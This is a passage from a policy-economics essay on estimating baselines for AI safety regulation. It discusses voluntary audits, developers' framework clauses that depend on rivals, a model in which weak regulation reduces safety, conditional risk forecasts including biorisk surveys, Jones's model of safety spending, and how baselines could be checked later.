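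This reasoning can go wrong if analysts repeat it. Each time a government considered an audit rule, analysts could assume that the prospect of a later rule would keep the audits going without it. They would then never credit any rule with the audits, even though the audits depended on the expectation that some government would eventually act.

### What might keep the audits going

Some developers would continue without any prospect of a rule. An insurer that would have to pay for an incident has reason to insist on safeguards whatever legislators do. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy a model that only its developer has tested. A developer may also want audits as evidence that it took reasonable care, in case someone sues. Rejecting the rule could strengthen that last motive, because without an official standard to point to, a developer would need another way to show that its precautions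 were adequate. If pressures like these kept *p* at 0.9 after a rejection, −$0.26bn would be the correct estimate and the government should not adopt the rule.

Courts may make some precautions compulsory. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, for example, seeks changes at OpenAI. If a court ordered specific safeguards, they would belong in OpenAI's baseline as legal requirements, regardless of the company's motives.

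Incidents are harder to classify. They prompted most of the pauses of 2026, although no law required those pauses. But an incident also makes new rules more likely, so a developer that tightens its safeguards afterwards may be responding to the danger, to the prospect of regulation or to both.

An analyst could separate these motives by comparing developers that face different threats of regulation. For retrospective studies of a regulation, EPA suggests comparing the regulated firms with similar ones that remained unregulated. The same approach could be adapted to compare developers just below a bill's size threshold with those just above it. If both groups commission audits about equally often, the bill is probably not the main reason they do so. The evidence would be weak, since few companies are near any threshold and a growing company just below one may expect to cross it soon.

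An analyst may learn more from documents. An insurance policy that makes an audit a condition of cover is good evidence that the audit would continue after a rejection, at least until the policy expires. A board paper recommending the audit as a way to avoid legislation would be good evidence that the audit might stop. If these documents are unavailable, the analyst can calculate the result with both 0.6 and 0.9, as EPA advises when voluntary action is an important source of uncertainty.

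### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers also respond to one another, and some have put this in writing. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened and judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

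The thresholds in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 depended on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival released a model with the same dangerous ability, that could therefore change how Meta classified its own. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, some of the company's decisions to delay also depend on how careful its rivals are.

Developers often revise their frameworks, so an analyst has to check the version in force for clauses that let the developer lower its safeguards. A developer that uses such a clause is still following its framework, so complying with SB 53 would not rule out a reduction in safeguards.

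The argument for the clauses is reasonable. If one company already offers a dangerous capability to anyone who asks, another company's safeguards prevent less harm because attackers can go elsewhere. But by the same argument, one careless release could lower protection across the industry. OpenAI's last condition limits this decline but doesn't prevent it, because a company needs few safeguards to be more protective than a developer with almost none.

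### Why separate forecasts fail

Suppose again that two developers of equal size commission the voluntary audits. Each has a 20 per cent chance of stopping for reasons of its own, independently of the other. An analyst who studies each developer separately will set *p* at 0.8 and find that the rule has an expected net benefit of −$0.12bn a year.

Now suppose that if one developer stops, there is a 75 per cent chance that the other follows. The chance that both continue is still 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). There is a 32 per cent chance that exactly one stops for its own reasons, and the other follows in three-quarters of those cases. The chance that only one stops is therefore 8 per cent, and the chance that both do is 28 per cent. Each developer's overall chance of continuing is 68 per cent, and the rule has an expected net benefit of about $0.05bn.

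Correcting each developer's figure to 0.68 is enough only if stopping one audit always adds the same amount of harm. In both cases in the table, each developer has a 68 per cent chance of continuing, and harm is $8bn a year if both continue and $10bn if both stop, as before. The cases differ in the harm assumed when only one stops.

| Expected net benefit of the rule, $bn a year | Harm is $8.5bn if one stops | Harm is $9bn if one stops | Harm is $9.5bn if one stops |
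|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide independently | −0.17 | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Developers follow each other | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

The first column might apply if the developers' models share the same flaws, so that auditing either model reveals most of them. The last column matches the argument behind OpenAI's clause, because most of the damage occurs once one developer drops its protection. Copying makes the rule look better in the first column and worse in the last, even though each developer's chance of continuing is the same in both rows.

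A joint baseline therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of conduct, such as both developers continuing or only one. To estimate them, the analyst has to ask each developer what it would do if a particular rival stopped, how it would find out, and how quickly it would react. An event that affects everyone, such as an election or an insurer leaving the market, should enter the forecast once, as a common cause. The work grows quickly with the number of developers. Five developers that can each continue or stop give 32 combinations, so an analyst would have to group the less important ones.

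A joint baseline may also show that a rule affects developers it does not bind. In the middle column, suppose that developers follow each other and that a rule compels only the first to keep its audits. The second can no longer follow the first in dropping them, so its chance of continuing rises from 68 per cent to 80 per cent. The rule yields about $0.22bn a year from the first developer and another $0.08bn from the second. An analyst who looked only at the regulated company would miss the gain from the second.

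Some economic models of AI safety include only one developer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a single lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. The model represents the threat of a rival overtaking the lab as a 12-month limit on delay. In one scenario, the lab shifts computing power from customers to safety research early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent. Gan presents these figures as results of assumed risks, not as estimates. Treating the 24-point fall as a rule's incremental benefit would also mean assuming that rivals did not cut their own safety work to win the customers the lab had turned away.

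The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which several firms race to develop advanced AI. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, they find that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. The project's benefits would then include greater caution at companies that received no money and faced no new rule.

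### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Other firms' responses can also make a rule's incremental benefit negative. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could happen between a company that makes a general-purpose model and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In the simplest version of their game, the firms choose only how much to invest in safety. With the costs and revenues set to convenient values, and an equal split of revenue, it runs as follows:

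1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the model, the finished product or both.
2. The model maker raises safety from zero to *x*, at a cost of *x*².
3. The application firm raises it further, from *x* to *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)².
4. The product earns revenue of *y*, and each firm gets half. If either firm withdraws, neither gets anything.

Without a rule, the application firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. It stops at 0.25, however much safety the model maker has provided. Any safety the model maker provides therefore raises the finished product's safety by the same amount, and the model maker also finds it worthwhile to provide 0.25. The product's safety is 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

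Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4, which is less than the firms already achieve. If the model maker invests nothing, the application firm must provide all 0.4. This costs 0.16, but its share of revenue is 0.2, so it complies and keeps a profit of 0.04. The model maker's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625, so its profit rises. It therefore stops investing, and the product becomes less safe. Without the rule, investing nothing would have reduced the model maker's profit, because the application firm would have added only 0.25.

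The table gives the results for this rule and two stronger ones.

| Minimum level of safety | Model maker provides | Application firm adds | Product's safety | Model maker's profit | Application firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the product | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

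With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the product reduces safety. Below 0.375, the model maker would lose more revenue than it saved. Above 0.5, the rule requires more safety than the firms would have provided without it, so it can't reduce safety unless they abandon the product. In the last row, both firms earn more than they would without a rule because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too.

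The effect also occurs at other values. Laufer and colleagues prove that, when costs rise with the square of investment, some weak rule on the application firm will reduce safety however the firms divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. The effect remains when the firms can also invest in performance, if both would invest in both safety and performance without a rule and spending on one does not make the other too much more expensive. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games and found rules that reduced safety under all three methods they tried for bargaining over revenue.

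Their result depends on the application firm being able to replace whatever safety the model maker leaves out. Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that a company adapting a model cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from it. If the application firm could not meet the standard alone, it would withdraw, and a model maker that had cut its investment would lose all its revenue. The game also assumes that enforcement is strict and that the model maker moves first, confident that the application firm will comply. Laufer says the game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

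Suppose harm would be $10bn a year with no safety investment, and each 0.1 of safety prevents $1bn of it. In the baseline, safety is 0.5 and expected harm is $5bn. With a minimum of 0.4 for the product, safety falls to 0.4 and expected harm rises to $6bn, so the rule's incremental benefit is −$1bn. An analyst who looked only at the application firm would see its investment rise from 0.25 to 0.4 and credit the rule with a benefit of $1.5bn. An analyst who noticed that the product already exceeded the minimum might conclude that the rule would have no effect.

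A rule that binds only the model maker never reduces safety in this game, so the result does not count against compulsory audits of frontier developers. It is more relevant to rules for companies that use AI in hiring or lending, if legislators impose no duties on the companies that supply the models. A model maker that expects such a rule may cut its safety work before the rule takes effect. An analyst who used that conduct as the baseline would overstate the risk without the rule, because dropping the rule would give the model maker a reason to invest in safety again.

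## Whether risk under existing policies can be forecast

Even if an analyst knew exactly what every developer would do, they would still need to know how much harm would follow. The audit example assumes $10bn of harm a year without audits. A real analysis would have to estimate that figure, probably starting from published forecasts of AI risk, most of which estimate something else.

When people are asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, most give an unconditional forecast, which averages over everything they think might happen, including laws that governments have not yet passed. A baseline requires a conditional forecast, which is the chance of catastrophe if existing policies continue and the government does not adopt the measure under study.

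The difference between forecast risk and risk under existing policies matters because forecasters expect new policies. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some respondents doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Others expected governments to act late because developers' own restraint would make action unnecessary, so their forecasts of harm presumably also depend on that restraint.

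### Taking expected policies out of a forecast

Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2 per cent. She thinks a proposed measure would halve the risk and has a 50 per cent chance of adoption, and her forecast already accounts for that chance. If the risk without the measure is *r*, her forecast is the average of *r* and *r*/2, or 0.75*r*. Setting this equal to 2 per cent gives an *r* of about 2.67 per cent. The measure would halve that, reducing the risk by about 1.33 percentage points. An analyst who took 2 per cent as the baseline and halved it would estimate a reduction of only 1 percentage point.

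More generally, if *F* is the forecast, *a* the chance of adoption and *e* the share of risk that the measure removes:

*r* = *F* ÷ (1 − *a* × *e*)

If adoption had a 10 per cent chance, the risk without the measure would be 2.11 per cent and the measure would remove 1.05 percentage points. At 90 per cent, the figures would be 3.64 per cent and 1.82 percentage points. The uncorrected forecast therefore understates a measure's benefit most when everyone expects the measure to pass.

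To make the correction, an analyst has to know what each forecaster assumed about adoption and effectiveness. Each forecaster will also have allowed for other laws that have not passed. EPA's rules keep such laws out of the primary baseline, so the analyst would have to remove their effects too.

If forecasters are asked directly for the risk with and without a measure, their answers may reflect the reasons for adopting it. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to prove dangerous, with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1 per cent risk. The measure would halve the risk in either case, but governments would adopt it only if AI proved dangerous. The risk is then 2.5 per cent in the futures with the measure and 1 per cent in the futures without it. A forecaster who reported both figures correctly would make the measure look harmful, although adopting it in every case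 would cut the average risk from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent. One way to avoid this problem is to ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decided whether governments adopted the measure.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Some of the best conditional evidence concerns epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely such an epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change under 13 scenarios for what large language models could do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59 per cent of the experts had expertise in both biosecurity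 and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had doctorates.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

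The last two rows come closest to a baseline and a policy scenario. The safeguards and screening together cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would save an expected 850 lives a year. At $12m per life, the value used in recent US air-pollution rules, the benefit would be $10.2bn a year, and more if the typical epidemic killed more than the minimum.

That figure would greatly overstate the benefit of a new rule for AI developers. It applies only if AI gives half of non-experts this ability. Part of the reduction comes from screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which a rule for AI developers would not require. Some developers already have filters against biological misuse, so part of the remaining reduction belongs in the baseline. The difference between two medians also need not equal the reduction that the median expert expects.

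The experts' 1.5 per cent figure has already been checked informally. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the baseline risk should then have risen fivefold, from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that a later survey of 77 forecasters again put the 2028 risk at 0.3 per cent. That survey asked about a slightly broader event, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people or did $1tn of damage. It also had different respondents, some of whom may not have known about o3's result, but a fivefold rise should still have been visible in their forecasts. The experts in the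 earlier survey may have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be more dangerous in practice than o3 turned out to be.

Individual forecasts also varied widely. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent. If a rule removed the same share of risk in each case, its estimated benefit would be 200 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the chance that, by 2050, there would be an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. The estimates were conditional on the speed of AI progress, not on safeguards. The median was 1 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 5 per cent if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An analyst could use these answers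 to build separate baselines for slow and rapid progress. The 4-point gap between them does not measure the benefit of a safety rule, because both answers already include whatever policies the experts expected in each scenario.

### Jones's model of safety spending

An economist can also start from an assumed risk and ask how much safety spending it would justify. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) does this for a single risk that AI kills everyone about ten years from now. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10m, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head. How much society should spend then depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

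Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk if society makes no effort to reduce it, and that spending could remove at most half of this. He also assumes that an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. If society spends a share *x* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk, in per cent, is roughly:

0.5 + 0.5 × *e*^(−6.9*x*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Spending 10 per cent of GDP a year adds up to a full year's GDP over the decade and leaves a risk of 0.75 per cent. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before and takes away more valuable consumption. Spending should stop when the risk removed by the next dollar is worth no more than the consumption given up. With these inputs, and no value placed on future generations, that point is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

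| Change to the main assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk without any effort is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk without any effort is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |

The best amount to spend can be large or zero, depending on the inputs. On the main assumptions, the first dollar of spending buys about $4.20 worth of safety. If the risk without any spending were 0.1 per cent, that dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth, and society should spend nothing. In 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges Jones chose, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP but was zero in a third of cases. The average depends heavily on those ranges, and rose to 20.7 per cent when Jones raised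 the upper limit on the risk without spending from 2 per cent to 10 per cent.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Jones's starting point assumes no effort to reduce the risk, so it isn't a business-as-usual baseline. Suppose, for illustration, that existing policies and voluntary safety work already cost 5 per cent of GDP a year and are as effective as Jones assumes. The baseline risk would then be about 0.85 per cent, and the best policy would be to spend another 10.8 per cent of GDP. That extra spending would reduce the risk by 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for the whole programme, including existing spending. An analyst who entered 0.85 per cent into the model as the risk with no effort would recommend too much extra spending, about 14 per cent of GDP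 instead of 10.8.

The model also doesn't measure whether a particular rule is effective. A dollar spent on audits might reduce risk by much more than the average safety dollar, or by nothing. The model is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. As in break-even analysis, these are disagreements about whether the risk is above or below the threshold for more spending. Two people who put the starting risk at 1 and 2 per cent should both want a great deal more spending, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent should want none unless the measure is unusually effective.

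### How accurate the forecasts have been

Experts have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict AI's best score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the institute's article *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented below the article that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

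The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports predictions of the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. AI had therefore made most of the progress predicted for the year with more than seven months left.

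Forecasters underestimated AI test scores but overestimated how much AI would help people in practice, so their errors do not justify raising every harm forecast. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the language models of mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. When Parry and colleagues showed these results to 65 of the forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and the rest did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

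The trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about today's models. It is useful here because it separates the steps between a test score and a death. A model may pass a virology test without helping a novice in a laboratory, and a novice who can make a virus may not want to release one. Forecasters can be too low on one step and too high on the next, so an analyst can't tell from their record on test scores whether to raise or lower the final figure.

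The superforecasters were more accurate about the trial than the virologists, who expected 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. The 15 people with the best predictions also gave lower estimates of outbreak risk: their median was 0.18 per cent before they saw the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. An analyst might give their views extra weight, but 15 people is a small group, and skill at predicting a laboratory trial may not carry over to predicting epidemics.

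Forecasts of rare harms are almost impossible to score directly. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that none will occur in ten years. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, the chance is still 86 per cent. A decade without such an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for one baseline over another five times as high.

More common harms will give better evidence of whether forecasts are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI, which were nearly $21bn in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25bn if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31bn if it is rapid. The FBI's figures will show how close these predictions were, although much of the fraud they cover has little to do with frontier AI. The median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance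 that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100bn of damage by 2050. The threshold for deaths is about the same as in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but the threshold for damage is 100 times higher. Accurate forecasts of such events would still be only indirect evidence about forecasts of much larger ones.

### Compliance costs in a moving baseline

AI progress also changes the cost side of the baseline. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) argues that future AI systems will do much of the work that AI rules require, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, watching for security incidents and writing reports. An estimate based on today's prices would then overstate a rule's cost. The paper's example is the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon emissions from power stations, whose estimated cost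 fell well below the original figure, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

Some costs will not fall much. People will still have to guard data centres, and some tests need humans to try to break a model's safeguards. Automated work still needs computing power, as OpenAI's expanded monitoring shows. If a rule made developers wait six months before publishing a model's weights, software could not shorten the wait. O'Keefe and Frazier are also making a prediction, and they have no measured savings from frontier developers to support it.

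In the audit example, a modest fall in the cost of audits would change the result. If voluntary audits would continue without the rule, the rule loses $0.4bn a year, because the audits it adds cost $2.4bn and prevent $2bn of harm. The rule would break even if audits cost one-sixth less, and would have a net benefit of $0.8bn if they cost half as much. But cheaper audits would also attract more volunteers. If, at half the original cost, developers responsible for half of the added audits' costs and benefits commissioned them voluntarily, the rule's net benefit would drop to $0.4bn. An analyst who lowers the price of audits in the policy scenario therefore has to lower it in the baseline as well, and estimate which developers would then commission them voluntarily.

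O'Keefe and Frazier suggest writing rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In one of their examples, a duty would begin after the Commerce Department found a tool that could determine whether the law covered a model, with error rates of at most 1 per cent, for no more than $10,000 a model. This would limit the cost of a mistaken rule, but the analyst would not know when the duty would begin, and the baseline would have to include the harm done before then. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI might develop dangerous abilities before the tool exists.

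### Checking a baseline afterwards

Agencies seldom find out how accurate their baselines were. EPA says that studies of its rules after they take effect are relatively rare and that many are partial, for example measuring emissions but not health effects. It is considering including data collection in new rules so that analysts can evaluate them later.

An AI regulator could make its baseline easier to check by publishing it, with a date, before deciding on a rule. The baseline would need to predict things that people can observe within a few years, such as how many developers will commission audits, what the audits will cost and how many serious incidents developers will report. Each prediction would include a probability so that anyone could score it later. The Brier score, a common method, sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is counted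 as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave an 80 per cent chance that a developer would continue its audits would get a penalty of 0.04 if it did and 0.64 if it didn't.

If the government rejects the rule, the forecast of *p* can be tested directly by observing whether voluntary audits continue. But governments are more likely to reject a rule when they expect voluntary practice to last, so forecasting methods that are accurate in those cases may not be accurate for the rules governments adopt.

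If the government adopts the rule, the analyst has to check the baseline against developers that the rule doesn't cover. Suppose that half of the covered developers have audits before the rule, and that the published baseline predicts 60 per cent by 2030 without it. Among similar developers outside the rule, the share with audits rises from 30 to 50 per cent over the same period. If the covered developers would have followed the same trend, 70 per cent would have had audits without the rule, so the baseline was 10 points too low and overstated the rule's effect.

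The comparison could also use developers that come under a rule later. If another state copied Illinois's audit duty in 2030, an analyst could compare developers subject to the Illinois duty from 2028 with those covered only by the later law.

Plans at frontier developers change within months, so the regulator would also have to revise the baseline on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, and keep every old version public. Otherwise it could replace a poor forecast just before the result came in. The Forecasting Research Institute has shown that repeating forecasting questions is practical. In 2025 it asked 264 experts and superforecasters about AI's effect on society, then asked again nine months later, and both groups on average expected a larger effect the second time. If a baseline moves in the same direction at every revision, the people revising it are probably reacting too slowly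 to the evidence.

With so few frontier developers, even a careful check will often be inconclusive. Suppose that five developers commission voluntary audits, the government rejects the rule and all five continue. The chance of this outcome is 59 per cent if each developer had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, and 17 per cent if each had a 70 per cent chance. The result is evidence for the higher figure but does not rule out the lower one, which is just below the break-even value. If the developers copy one another, five decisions may provide little more evidence than one.

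Spillovers also make the comparison groups unreliable. Suppose each group in the example above has ten developers, so the rise from 30 to 50 per cent means that two more developers outside the rule had audits. If one of those two acted only because the rule had made audits normal in the industry, the trend without the rule was 10 points, and the original baseline of 60 per cent was exactly right. Whether the baseline passes then depends on one company's motives. Spillovers can also make the rule look more effective than it is. If covered developers move risky work to a country without the rule, practice there gets worse, and the comparison counts harm that has only moved as harm prevented.

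A state that adopts a rule later is a less useful comparison for AI than for a local pollutant, because developers sell the same models nearly everywhere. An audit for Illinois covers a model that people in Texas also use, and an unaudited model released abroad can harm people in both states. Analysts may be able to compare what developers do under different laws, but they can't treat the harm in each place as the result of that place's rules.
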